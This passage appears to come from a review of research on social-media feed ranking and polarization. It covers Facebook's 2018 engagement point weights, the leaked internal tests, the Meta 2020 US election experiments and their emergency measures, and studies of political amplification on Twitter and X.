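| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text, so an insult could earn as many points as a condolence. Published accounts of the points don't fully agree. CBS News gives ordinary comments 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz give event replies 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment between strangers was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

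Hagey and Horwitz describe these points as a way to measure the change's success, which is different from scoring each post. But *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the ranking itself used similar values, with a reaction worth five likes and a reply worth up to 30.

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked for a while. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts of its effect on time spent conflict. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, but Metz cites an internal note that it rose in News Feed. MSI reduced the number of active Android users in India, and by September 2018 Facebook had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

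### Complaints from publishers and parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled to get attention. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

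That November, a Facebook researcher partly backed the complaint, finding that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments got more clicks. The same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. But a provocative topic can attract both angry comments and clicks under any ranking, so this correlation doesn't show how much the new formula contributed.

Political parties told Facebook much the same thing. In an April 2019 report on a research trip to Europe, staff wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Stars and Stripes (2021) adds that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

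These complaints suggest that professional posters changed what they produced in response to the ranking, an effect on supply that the YouTube bots could not test. However, the Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct. A count of their posts before and after the change would have been stronger evidence.

Data from outside Facebook is also inconclusive. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain much of the increase. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US parties. Total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers said that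 the timing fitted the ranking change but that they couldn't establish the cause.

### The weight of an angry reaction

From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Publicly, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook cut the weight to four likes in 2018. The following year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content, but managers rejected proposals to treat anger differently from other emotions. In 2020, Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

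Public relations played some part in this. According to a July 2020 planning document that Metz quotes, staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is unusually direct evidence that a ranking weight affected what people saw. It also weakens the assumption that reducing harmful content must reduce engagement. But Merrill and Oremus give no effect sizes, and Facebook stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes, so the angry reaction's weight may not explain the whole effect.

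Reason objected that "love" had also counted for more than a like and that people used it about 25 times as often as "angry". The totals support this objection. Each week, users left 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At one point per like and five per love or angry reaction, likes would earn 63 billion points, loves 55 billion and angry reactions about 2 billion. Angry reactions contributed a small share of the points, but they could still decide which political posts ranked highest because they were concentrated on a minority of posts. Hostile comments probably mattered more, since each could be worth many likes and Facebook kept counting them after it stopped counting angry reactions.

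Other weights had effects that nobody at the company seems to have intended. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a small number scored as high as a billion. Facebook's standard penalty for a bad post could halve its score, but a post that started with a billion points would still be at the top of the feed.

Facebook also tended to give new features high weights to encourage people to use them. Live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts, and staff wrote that this had helped several low-quality videos go viral very quickly. Like X's boost for paying customers, the weighting was partly a business decision.

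### Removing predicted reshares

Data scientists also tested a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". A model predicted how many comments and shares a post would collect as it passed down a chain of reshares, and the ranking favoured posts with high predictions. A post could rise in someone's feed because other people were likely to comment on it or share it later.

In early tests, reducing this term for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how much the earlier change had reduced the spread of false content.

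One leaked note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, sets out a fuller test. Facebook planned to include 4% of users in most of the countries it considered most at risk of violence, excluding the US, for a month. One percent would form the control group and the other 3% would be spread across three changes:

- slowing posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares
- demoting posts that were two or more reshares away from the original
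- removing the downstream-share prediction for every post, whatever its subject

The team wanted to cover all subjects because its software for recognizing political posts missed many of them in these countries. It planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", MSI and visits. Under the note, one colleague asked whether reshare depth would be linked to misinformation elsewhere, as it was in US data, and another pointed to work on India and Indonesia.

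The design is close to what attribution requires, because it uses random assignment and changes one part of the ranking at a time. The note contains only the plan, though, and none of the planned measures covers what people believed or did offline. The trial would probably have understated the effect of a full launch, because users outside it would have kept most reshare chains going.

### Switching ranking off

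Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) recounts a February 2018 test in which a Facebook researcher switched off nearly all ranking for 0.05% of users. Eckles, who reviewed a key document from the test, told the Senate that these users saw far more spam and other likely bad content and hid many more posts. They also spent more time on Facebook and brought in more revenue, which Eckles took as a sign that the existing ranking was clearly not built to maximize either in the short run. The internal report warned that the effects might reverse as people removed friends, left groups or lost interest.

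Three months later another employee made a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee wrote that usage drops immediately when ranking is disabled, which is hard to reconcile with the February result. The presentation also included an argument against ranking. Good ranking hides dull or annoying posts, so people can accept almost anyone as a friend without making their feeds worse, and bad content then has more connections through which to spread.

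If that is right, the February test was unfair to chronological feeds, because its users still had the friend lists they had built under ranking. Tech Policy Press's *What can we learn from the first studies* notes that the Facebook Papers never mention a chronological feed as a reasonable alternative, partly for reasons like this.

Staff also used test accounts, much as outside researchers use sock puppets. In 2019 one researcher created an account for a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina, and within days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. The test shows what the recommender offered such an account, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the 2018 points, because Facebook suggests groups through a separate system from the one that ranks News Feed.

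### Facebook's reply

Facebook set out its defence in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo sent to staff shortly before Haugen appeared on television. The company argued that US polarization began rising decades before social media, and that polarization has fallen in several countries where social media is popular. Polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps with no ranking. The company said that research on wellbeing had driven the 2018 change, and a spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested the change three times before launch. Zuckerberg later accused news organizations of using the documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company.

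The argument about history is a good answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. In most of their warnings, staff made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for hostile posts, and the memo does little to rebut it. Facebook conceded that the change made people more likely to see posts from relatives and old classmates with extreme views. It pointed out that hate speech had fallen to about 0.05% on the platform, but a party can run an entirely negative campaign without breaking hate-speech rules.

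In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The company's data scientists had made a similar argument in 2019.

The wellbeing claim is harder to judge. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had declined, but people can dislike a feed without being less happy. The leaked files also include a survey connected with a 2018 holdback group, and comparing users against such a group is a better way to measure these effects. Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz reports a measured effect on general wellbeing, so their accounts don't show whether the change achieved its stated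 purpose or made people unhappier.

### How far to trust the documents

Haugen's files showed outsiders the points themselves and tests that changed them, which the YouTube audits could not do. But she had worked on a team whose job was to find problems, so her selection probably contains more about failures than a random sample of Facebook's research would. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, put the total at more than 1,300 documents. Gizmodo has published many of them in redacted batches but withheld two notes from its series on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information.

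Most of the leaked files are posts and comment threads from Facebook's internal social network, a former integrity employee told Newton in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. A confident statement in one of them may therefore be a settled finding or one employee's opinion. In Slate's *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), researchers asked to see the files so they could tell which conclusions were firm. Harvard has since put more than 800 of them in a searchable archive, according to GIJN, but someone who reads a report on a test there still doesn't have the test's data.

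No one outside the company can repeat the tests on the feed as it was, because the feed has since changed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists later changes, including a further cut in political content in 2021 and the removal of the News tab in 2024.

The leaked ranking tests mostly counted posts, clicks and visits, and their largest gap is the lack of data on users' beliefs. Facebook had shown years earlier that it could measure more. Before the 2012 US election, it randomly assigned over a million Americans to a feed that showed news from established outlets more prominently. Eckles reports that a preliminary analysis found greater political knowledge, altered policy preferences and higher turnout. That trial promoted a type of content and left the engagement formula largely unchanged, so it shows that ranking can affect politics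 but not that rewarding comments and reshares made anyone more hostile. Trials with outside academics around the 2020 election later measured attitudes directly.

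## The Facebook and Instagram experiments of the 2020 US election

In early 2020 Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, began planning trials with outside academics that would measure users' political attitudes as well as their activity. Around that November's presidential election, the researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers for three months and surveyed them during that time. The changes greatly affected what people saw and, in one trial, how long they spent on the platform, but their political attitudes barely changed.

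### Who controlled the research

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. The founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and researchers, had recommended the two, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Under the terms described in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. The lead academic authors had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not block a result. The team also preregistered its analyses, filing its hypotheses and methods before the data became available.

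Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company. This protected their reputation but limited their access. Academics who work with a platform often become temporary employees to handle raw data. These academics did not, so Meta's staff kept the individual records, while the academics checked code and sometimes watched analyses over a shared screen. The Annenberg School's description of this as no-strings-attached access is too generous. Other researchers can now apply to check the results using de-identified data in an archive at the University of Michigan.

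In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed the project's official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin. Wagner observed about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews with people on both sides of the partnership. In a commentary for *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

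One of his reasons concerns engagement optimization. The academics could choose among fairly simple changes, such as a chronological feed, but Meta did not let them design new ones that required engineering work. None of the trials published so far changed the weights on predicted comments or shares while leaving the rest of the ranking alone. In the leaked note on reshares, Facebook's own staff had planned a test much closer to that.

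Former Meta employees also told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything. In one case, academics asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After Science had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

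### Three changes to the feed

The trial that attracted the most attention, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. A second trial, led by Andrew Guess, removed every reshared post. The third, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), kept the ranking but pushed down all posts from friends, groups and pages whose estimated politics matched the participant's.

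| Change | Participants, including controls | Effect on use | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 21% less time on Facebook | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook |
| No reshares | About 23,000 on Facebook | About 5% less time | Much less political news |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | No significant change in time | Like-minded share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 36.2% |

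None of the three produced a significant change in affective polarization or in the other main political attitudes.

The chronological feed changed several things at once. It cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Some users also moved to TikTok and YouTube. If uncivil posts and posts from untrustworthy sources both make people more hostile, the two changes in content could have nearly cancelled out.

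Removing reshares made people less informed about the news. Guess explained to Princeton SPIA that reshares do spread misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing them all reduces both trustworthy and untrustworthy news, so the finding is compatible with Facebook's internal evidence against reshares.

In the like-minded trial, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts on a typical day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person in the treatment group saw 255, of which 92 were from like-minded sources. Posts from the other political side replaced only some of the missing like-minded posts, rising from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, because people follow few accounts they disagree with. Posts from sources without a clear leaning replaced more of them. The treatment group also interacted with the remaining like-minded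 posts at a higher rate than the control group did.

Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight main measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct, and found no significant change in any of them. They also checked 272 estimates for subgroups, such as very conservative or politically unsophisticated users. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

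### How small an effect could the trials detect?

The researchers express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. In the like-minded trial, they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight measures, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. For affective polarization, the smallest effect they could reliably detect in the sample was 0.019, which would be about half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

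Dean Eckles wrote down his predictions before he saw the results and compared the two in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023). He predicted effects on survey answers of at most 0.02 standard deviations and expected effects that small to be hard for the trials to detect. Most of his predictions fell within the confidence intervals. So the null results are strong evidence against the idea that these features quickly transform a typical user's politics, but only weak evidence against a very small effect.

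In one of his incorrect forecasts, Eckles expected that removing reshares would reduce affective polarization by 0.02 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.005 to a rise of 0.030. This suggests that removing reshares from one person's feed probably would not make that person much less hostile in the short term.

Eckles also found that the chronological feed reduced news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations in the unweighted sample, a small exception to the null results. Guess and colleagues reported no significant effect on political knowledge in their main estimates, which weight participants to resemble Facebook's wider user base and are less precise than the unweighted ones.

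The changes also involved less political content than the percentages suggest. For the median US user, political posts made up only about 7% of the feed. At that rate, 51 fewer like-minded posts a day would mean three or four fewer political ones. The like-minded trial removed only about one of roughly eight uncivil posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their null results, along with the difficulty of persuading anyone during a bitter election.

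This partly supports Meta. If most users see little politics on Facebook, the feed's direct effect on their opinions may well be small. But critics worry most about atypical users. About a fifth of users, or tens of millions of people, got more than 75% of their posts from like-minded sources. The trials may also have missed people with unusual reactions, since only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation to the reshare trial agreed to take part.

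### Changing one feed and leaving the rest

Each trial changed the feeds of only a small share of users. In the like-minded trial, the treatment group was about one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users. Their friends still had ordinary feeds, and what those friends reshared depended on what they saw there. Publishers and politicians had no reason to write differently for so few readers.

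A simple model shows why this matters:

hostility = base + a × (own feed is ranked) + b × (share of all users with ranked feeds)

Here a is the effect of a person's own feed, and b is the effect of everyone else's, including any change in what publishers write. Suppose a is 0.5 points and b is 5. A trial that gives a few thousand people a chronological feed would find a difference of 0.5 points, because almost everyone else would still have a ranked feed, and that would affect both groups. Switching the whole country would reduce hostility by 5.5 points. The trial would correctly measure the effect of switching one person's feed but understate the effect of switching everyone's by a factor of eleven.

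Kevin Munger argues that the largest effects of social media come through producers, who respond to audience feedback and platform metrics, and that experiments on individual users miss these effects. A former Meta employee and a business-school professor made a similar case in Tech Policy Press, pointing out that the trials did not test whether engagement ranking rewards publishers and politicians for divisive posts. The European parties that complained to Facebook about its 2018 change described such an effect.

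But the trials don't estimate b, which could be zero or negative. The parties' complaints are also much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that reviews of the evidence give trials too much priority, because social media easily violates the assumptions behind trials when the outcome concerns a whole society. It recommends combining trials with observational studies, as epidemiologists and climate scientists do. That is reasonable, but the most serious version of the charge against engagement ranking then depends on evidence that is easier to dispute.

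Three months with a different feed might also be too short to undo the effects of the years many participants had already spent on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the changed feed varied with how long people had used the platform, which is some evidence against this, but they still called for longer experiments and for tests on new users.

For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. They warned that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it would calm them. A later experiment on X found that switching the platform's algorithm on and off had unequal effects.

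The choice of survey questions may also have mattered. Political attitudes are fairly stable, and Wagner thought that an election was the least likely time to see polarization fall. The article in Tech Policy Press describes an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which big ranking changes had no effect on users' general sense of wellbeing or meaning. It recommends asking people about specific bad experiences with content instead. The academics might have found larger effects with such questions, but on people's experience of Facebook rather than on their politics.

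### The emergency measures

More than a year after the first papers appeared, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the chronological trial. Meta called these changes "break-glass" measures and intended them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The trial's control group therefore saw a ranking that Meta was temporarily adjusting to reduce misinformation, which Guess and colleagues had not reported.

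Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a separate Meta dataset that records views of widely shared links. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to label more than a thousand news sources as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and tracked how often people viewed each kind. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was around 24% lower. Ratings from NewsGuard gave similar results.

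Guess and colleagues found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures could explain roughly half of that difference. With the chronological share set at 100, the ranked share is about 59. If the measures reduced the ranked share by 24% for the whole trial and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked share without them would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. That is 22% below the chronological share.

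On those assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. The true correction could be smaller, because the drop began about six weeks into a 13-week trial. It could also be larger if a surge of false claims about the election hid part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, so the calculation is only a rough estimate.

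The project's own later paper, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), provides further evidence. It followed about a billion posts that people had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. From July to the start of December, the number of posts that set off a chain of at least 100 reshares fell by about 30% overall and by about 90% among posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Among these false posts, the chains that reached 100 reshares also shrank, from an average of 770 reshares before 9 October to 495 during the two months of intensive measures that followed.

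Those two months covered about two-thirds of the chronological trial. But González-Bailón and colleagues treated the measures mainly as content moderation and wrote that, as far as they could tell, the ranking itself had not changed significantly. The objection is more serious if the ranking did change. Both groups lose a post that Meta removes or stops people from resharing, so the comparison remains fair, but lowering a post's rank makes it less visible only in the ranked feed.

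Outsiders can't tell how many of the 63 measures were of each kind, because Meta has not disclosed the timing and effects of most of them. The academics who worked on the reshare-chain study asked the company for more details and did not get them. They also cite research by Bandy and Diakopoulos suggesting that one measure, which Meta meant to promote credible news sources, had minimal effect. So although the fall in misinformation is well documented, it is unclear how much of it came from changes in ranking.

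### The authors' reply and the journal's response

Guess and colleagues accepted that their control condition had changed during the trial. According to *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* (Beckwith, 2024), they replied that this might limit how far the results generalize but did not invalidate them. They had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and they agreed that readers should not extend the findings to other versions of the algorithm.

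They are right that random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the two feeds people actually had. But readers wanted to know about Facebook's ordinary ranking, and the paper had suggested that algorithms might not be the root cause of growing polarization. A study of an unusually restrained algorithm provides less support for that suggestion.

Science published the criticism and the reply in September 2024 with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the criticism did not warrant a correction. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that he wanted people who cited the paper before the next election to know about the criticism. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study,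 which is hard to reconcile with the academics' unanswered request for details.

The criticism most weakens claims about exposure to misinformation. The trial is not good evidence that Facebook's normal ranking reduces untrustworthy content by 41%. The criticism affects the findings on time spent much less, since the emergency measures targeted a small part of the feed.

If the measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, they widened the difference in such content between the two groups, yet people's attitudes still did not diverge. That strengthens the evidence that short-term exposure to untrustworthy content has little effect on the average person. But the trial could also have missed hostility that the algorithm causes only when the measures are not in place. The reshare and like-minded trials have less of this problem because their treatment and control groups both had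 ranked feeds subject to the measures.

### How Meta presented the findings

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the first four papers in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023). He wrote that the findings added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization or meaningfully affect political attitudes, but acknowledged that they would not settle every debate.

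Wagner told Hendrix that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and Science objected too. Wagner said no serious researcher thinks social media is the only cause of polarization, so it is unsurprising that the trials did not show it to be. Meta had also wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected. The academics' own announcement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), put more emphasis on how strongly algorithms shape people's experience on the platforms. It also reported that the tested changes did not sway attitudes.

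The order of publication probably helped Meta as well. Its researchers had expected the feed experiments to show small effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Wagner noted that this could be innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But the choice meant most early headlines were about null results.

One of the first four papers, whose findings were less favourable to the company, examined political news seen by 208 million US users. It compared three audiences for each story: users who could have seen it because of whom they followed, those who did see it, and those who clicked or reacted. Liberals and conservatives were more separate at each step. The researchers concluded that both the algorithm and users' own behaviour contributed. Solomon Messing disputed this in a letter to Science, arguing that the data on individual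 links did not support the claim about ranking, and the researchers published a response. The comparison was also observational, so it could not isolate the effect of the engagement objective.

### Later papers from the project

Meta and the academics planned 16 or 17 papers. By May 2025 six had appeared in journals, along with at least one working paper, according to Iyer's updated list.

The largest change the project tested was removing the platform altogether. Matthew Gentzkow, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 for staying off for one week. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. It also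 reduced people's knowledge of the news by 0.098 standard deviations, and may have made them slightly better at recognizing misinformation. The researchers could rule out effects on turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

This experiment tests the whole product rather than its ranking, but it still helps interpret the null results. If leaving Facebook entirely changes a person's hostility so little over six weeks, the direct effect of the ranking over the same period is unlikely to be much larger, unless other parts of Facebook cancel it out. Like the feed trials, this experiment can't show what would happen if everyone left.

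In a 2025 working paper, the researchers reported that the same experiment had a small effect on mood. People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression. The improvement from leaving Instagram was not significant overall after correction, though the estimate for women aged 18 to 24 was 0.111 standard deviations. These effects are smaller than those of typical psychological treatments. They also reflect whatever people did with the time they got back, so they are not evidence about engagement ranking in particular.

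*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports another null result. The researchers removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election, in samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates. Most presidential ads had targeted the parties' own supporters and many asked for money, so the ads may have reached few people whose views they could change.

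In November 2025 Tucker and Jenny Allen wrote in *Science* about the limits of this kind of research. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarizes their point that real-world experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give. Wagner wanted access to raw data for researchers and legal protection for company scientists who share what they know. Until outsiders have a right to such access, a company can decide whether anyone repeats the 2020 trials with its ordinary algorithm as the control.

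## Political amplification on Twitter and X

Two large experiments have examined the political effects of the ranked feed on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X. In the first, Twitter's own researchers measured which politicians the ranking helped. In the second, outside academics worked without the company's cooperation and also measured whether the feed changed people's opinions.

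### Twitter's holdback group

Twitter had kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed since 2016 as a holdback group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. By June 2020 the groups contained about 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts, respectively, though only about 12% of them logged in on a given day.

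For any set of tweets, the researchers counted how many people in each group saw at least one of them that day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Because the ranked group was four times as large, they calculated, apart from a small correction for tweets that hardly anyone saw:

amplification = (people reached in ranked group ÷ (4 × people reached in chronological group) − 1) × 100%

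At 0%, equal shares of the two groups saw the tweets. At 100%, the ranked feed doubled their reach.

The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in the US, Japan, the UK, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, using tweets from April to August 2020. In every country except Germany, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the UK (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). Governing parties had no consistent advantage. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which is evidence against the idea that it favours extreme politicians.

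The results for US news were less clear. Using ratings from AllSides, Huszár and colleagues found that ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-leaning outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones. Using ratings from Ad Fontes Media, they found that the most left-wing outlets were amplified noticeably less than most other groups. The two organizations largely agree about which outlets are on the right but disagree about which are on the left.

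### What a party's score measures

The right-wing advantage disappeared in the results for individual politicians. Some gained up to 400% in reach and others lost reach, but party membership didn't predict which. The party and individual results can both be true because a party's score counts people who saw a tweet from any of its politicians, so the score depends on how much those politicians' audiences overlap.

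Suppose two parties have two politicians each. In a chronological feed, each politician reaches 100 people, and nobody sees both politicians from the same party. Ranking doubles each politician's reach to 200. If one party's politicians still reach separate audiences, the party's reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%. If the other party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero. Someone who saw one tweet also counts the same in the score as someone who saw fifty.

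Every major party had positive amplification, probably in part because people with the ranked feed saw more tweets of all kinds. That affects how high the scores are, but it doesn't by itself explain why the right scored higher.

The holdback group is a better baseline than most groups with chronological feeds, because its members had never used the ranked feed. Ranking had therefore not directly influenced whom they followed, although they still saw tweets that other people had found through it. Huszár and colleagues expected this indirect exposure to make them underestimate the effect of ranking. People in the ranked group had spent up to four years choosing whom to follow while using a ranked feed. The scores therefore combine the effects of the 2020 ranking and of any follows that earlier ranking had encouraged.

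### Why did the right gain more?

The researchers did not know what caused the pattern, even though they were all Twitter employees or paid consultants working with the company's own data. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently and left the mechanism to later work. In a statement about the study, Twitter wrote that explaining the pattern was "significantly more difficult" than identifying it, because the pattern arose from interactions between people and the platform.

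Twitter also wrote that amplification is a problem when it comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. This distinction is hard to maintain with engagement ranking. If conservative politicians' tweets draw more replies, a formula that rewards replies will promote those tweets even though nobody wrote a political preference into it.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether one side's posts are more engaging. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* points out that without data on who viewed each post, researchers can't separate people's response to a post from its exposure. Ranking may also have shaped the posts themselves, as Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*.

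The direction of amplification can also depend on the reader, so a feed can favour the right overall while favouring the left for some people. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that Twitter amplified far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left participants who already followed them.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from summer 2023, when X let all users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had always or mostly kept to their assigned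 feed.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

| Final survey | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched on (580) | Stayed algorithmic (1,918) | Switched off (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
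| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on increased the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and negative views of Ukraine's president, Zelensky, by 7.4 points. An index of all the questions about policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

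Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization, although *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving hostile posts up or down can change affective polarization. The switching experiment is therefore evidence that X's feed persuaded some people on current issues, but it doesn't support the more common accusation that ranking makes people hate the other party.

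Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed also had fewer posts from news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%). Although the algorithm shifted the feed to the right, liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, probably in part because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans.

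### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the unequal effects to the accounts people followed. Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. In their chronological feeds, which contain only posts from accounts they follow, conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who followed these activists and then turned the algorithm off would still see their posts.

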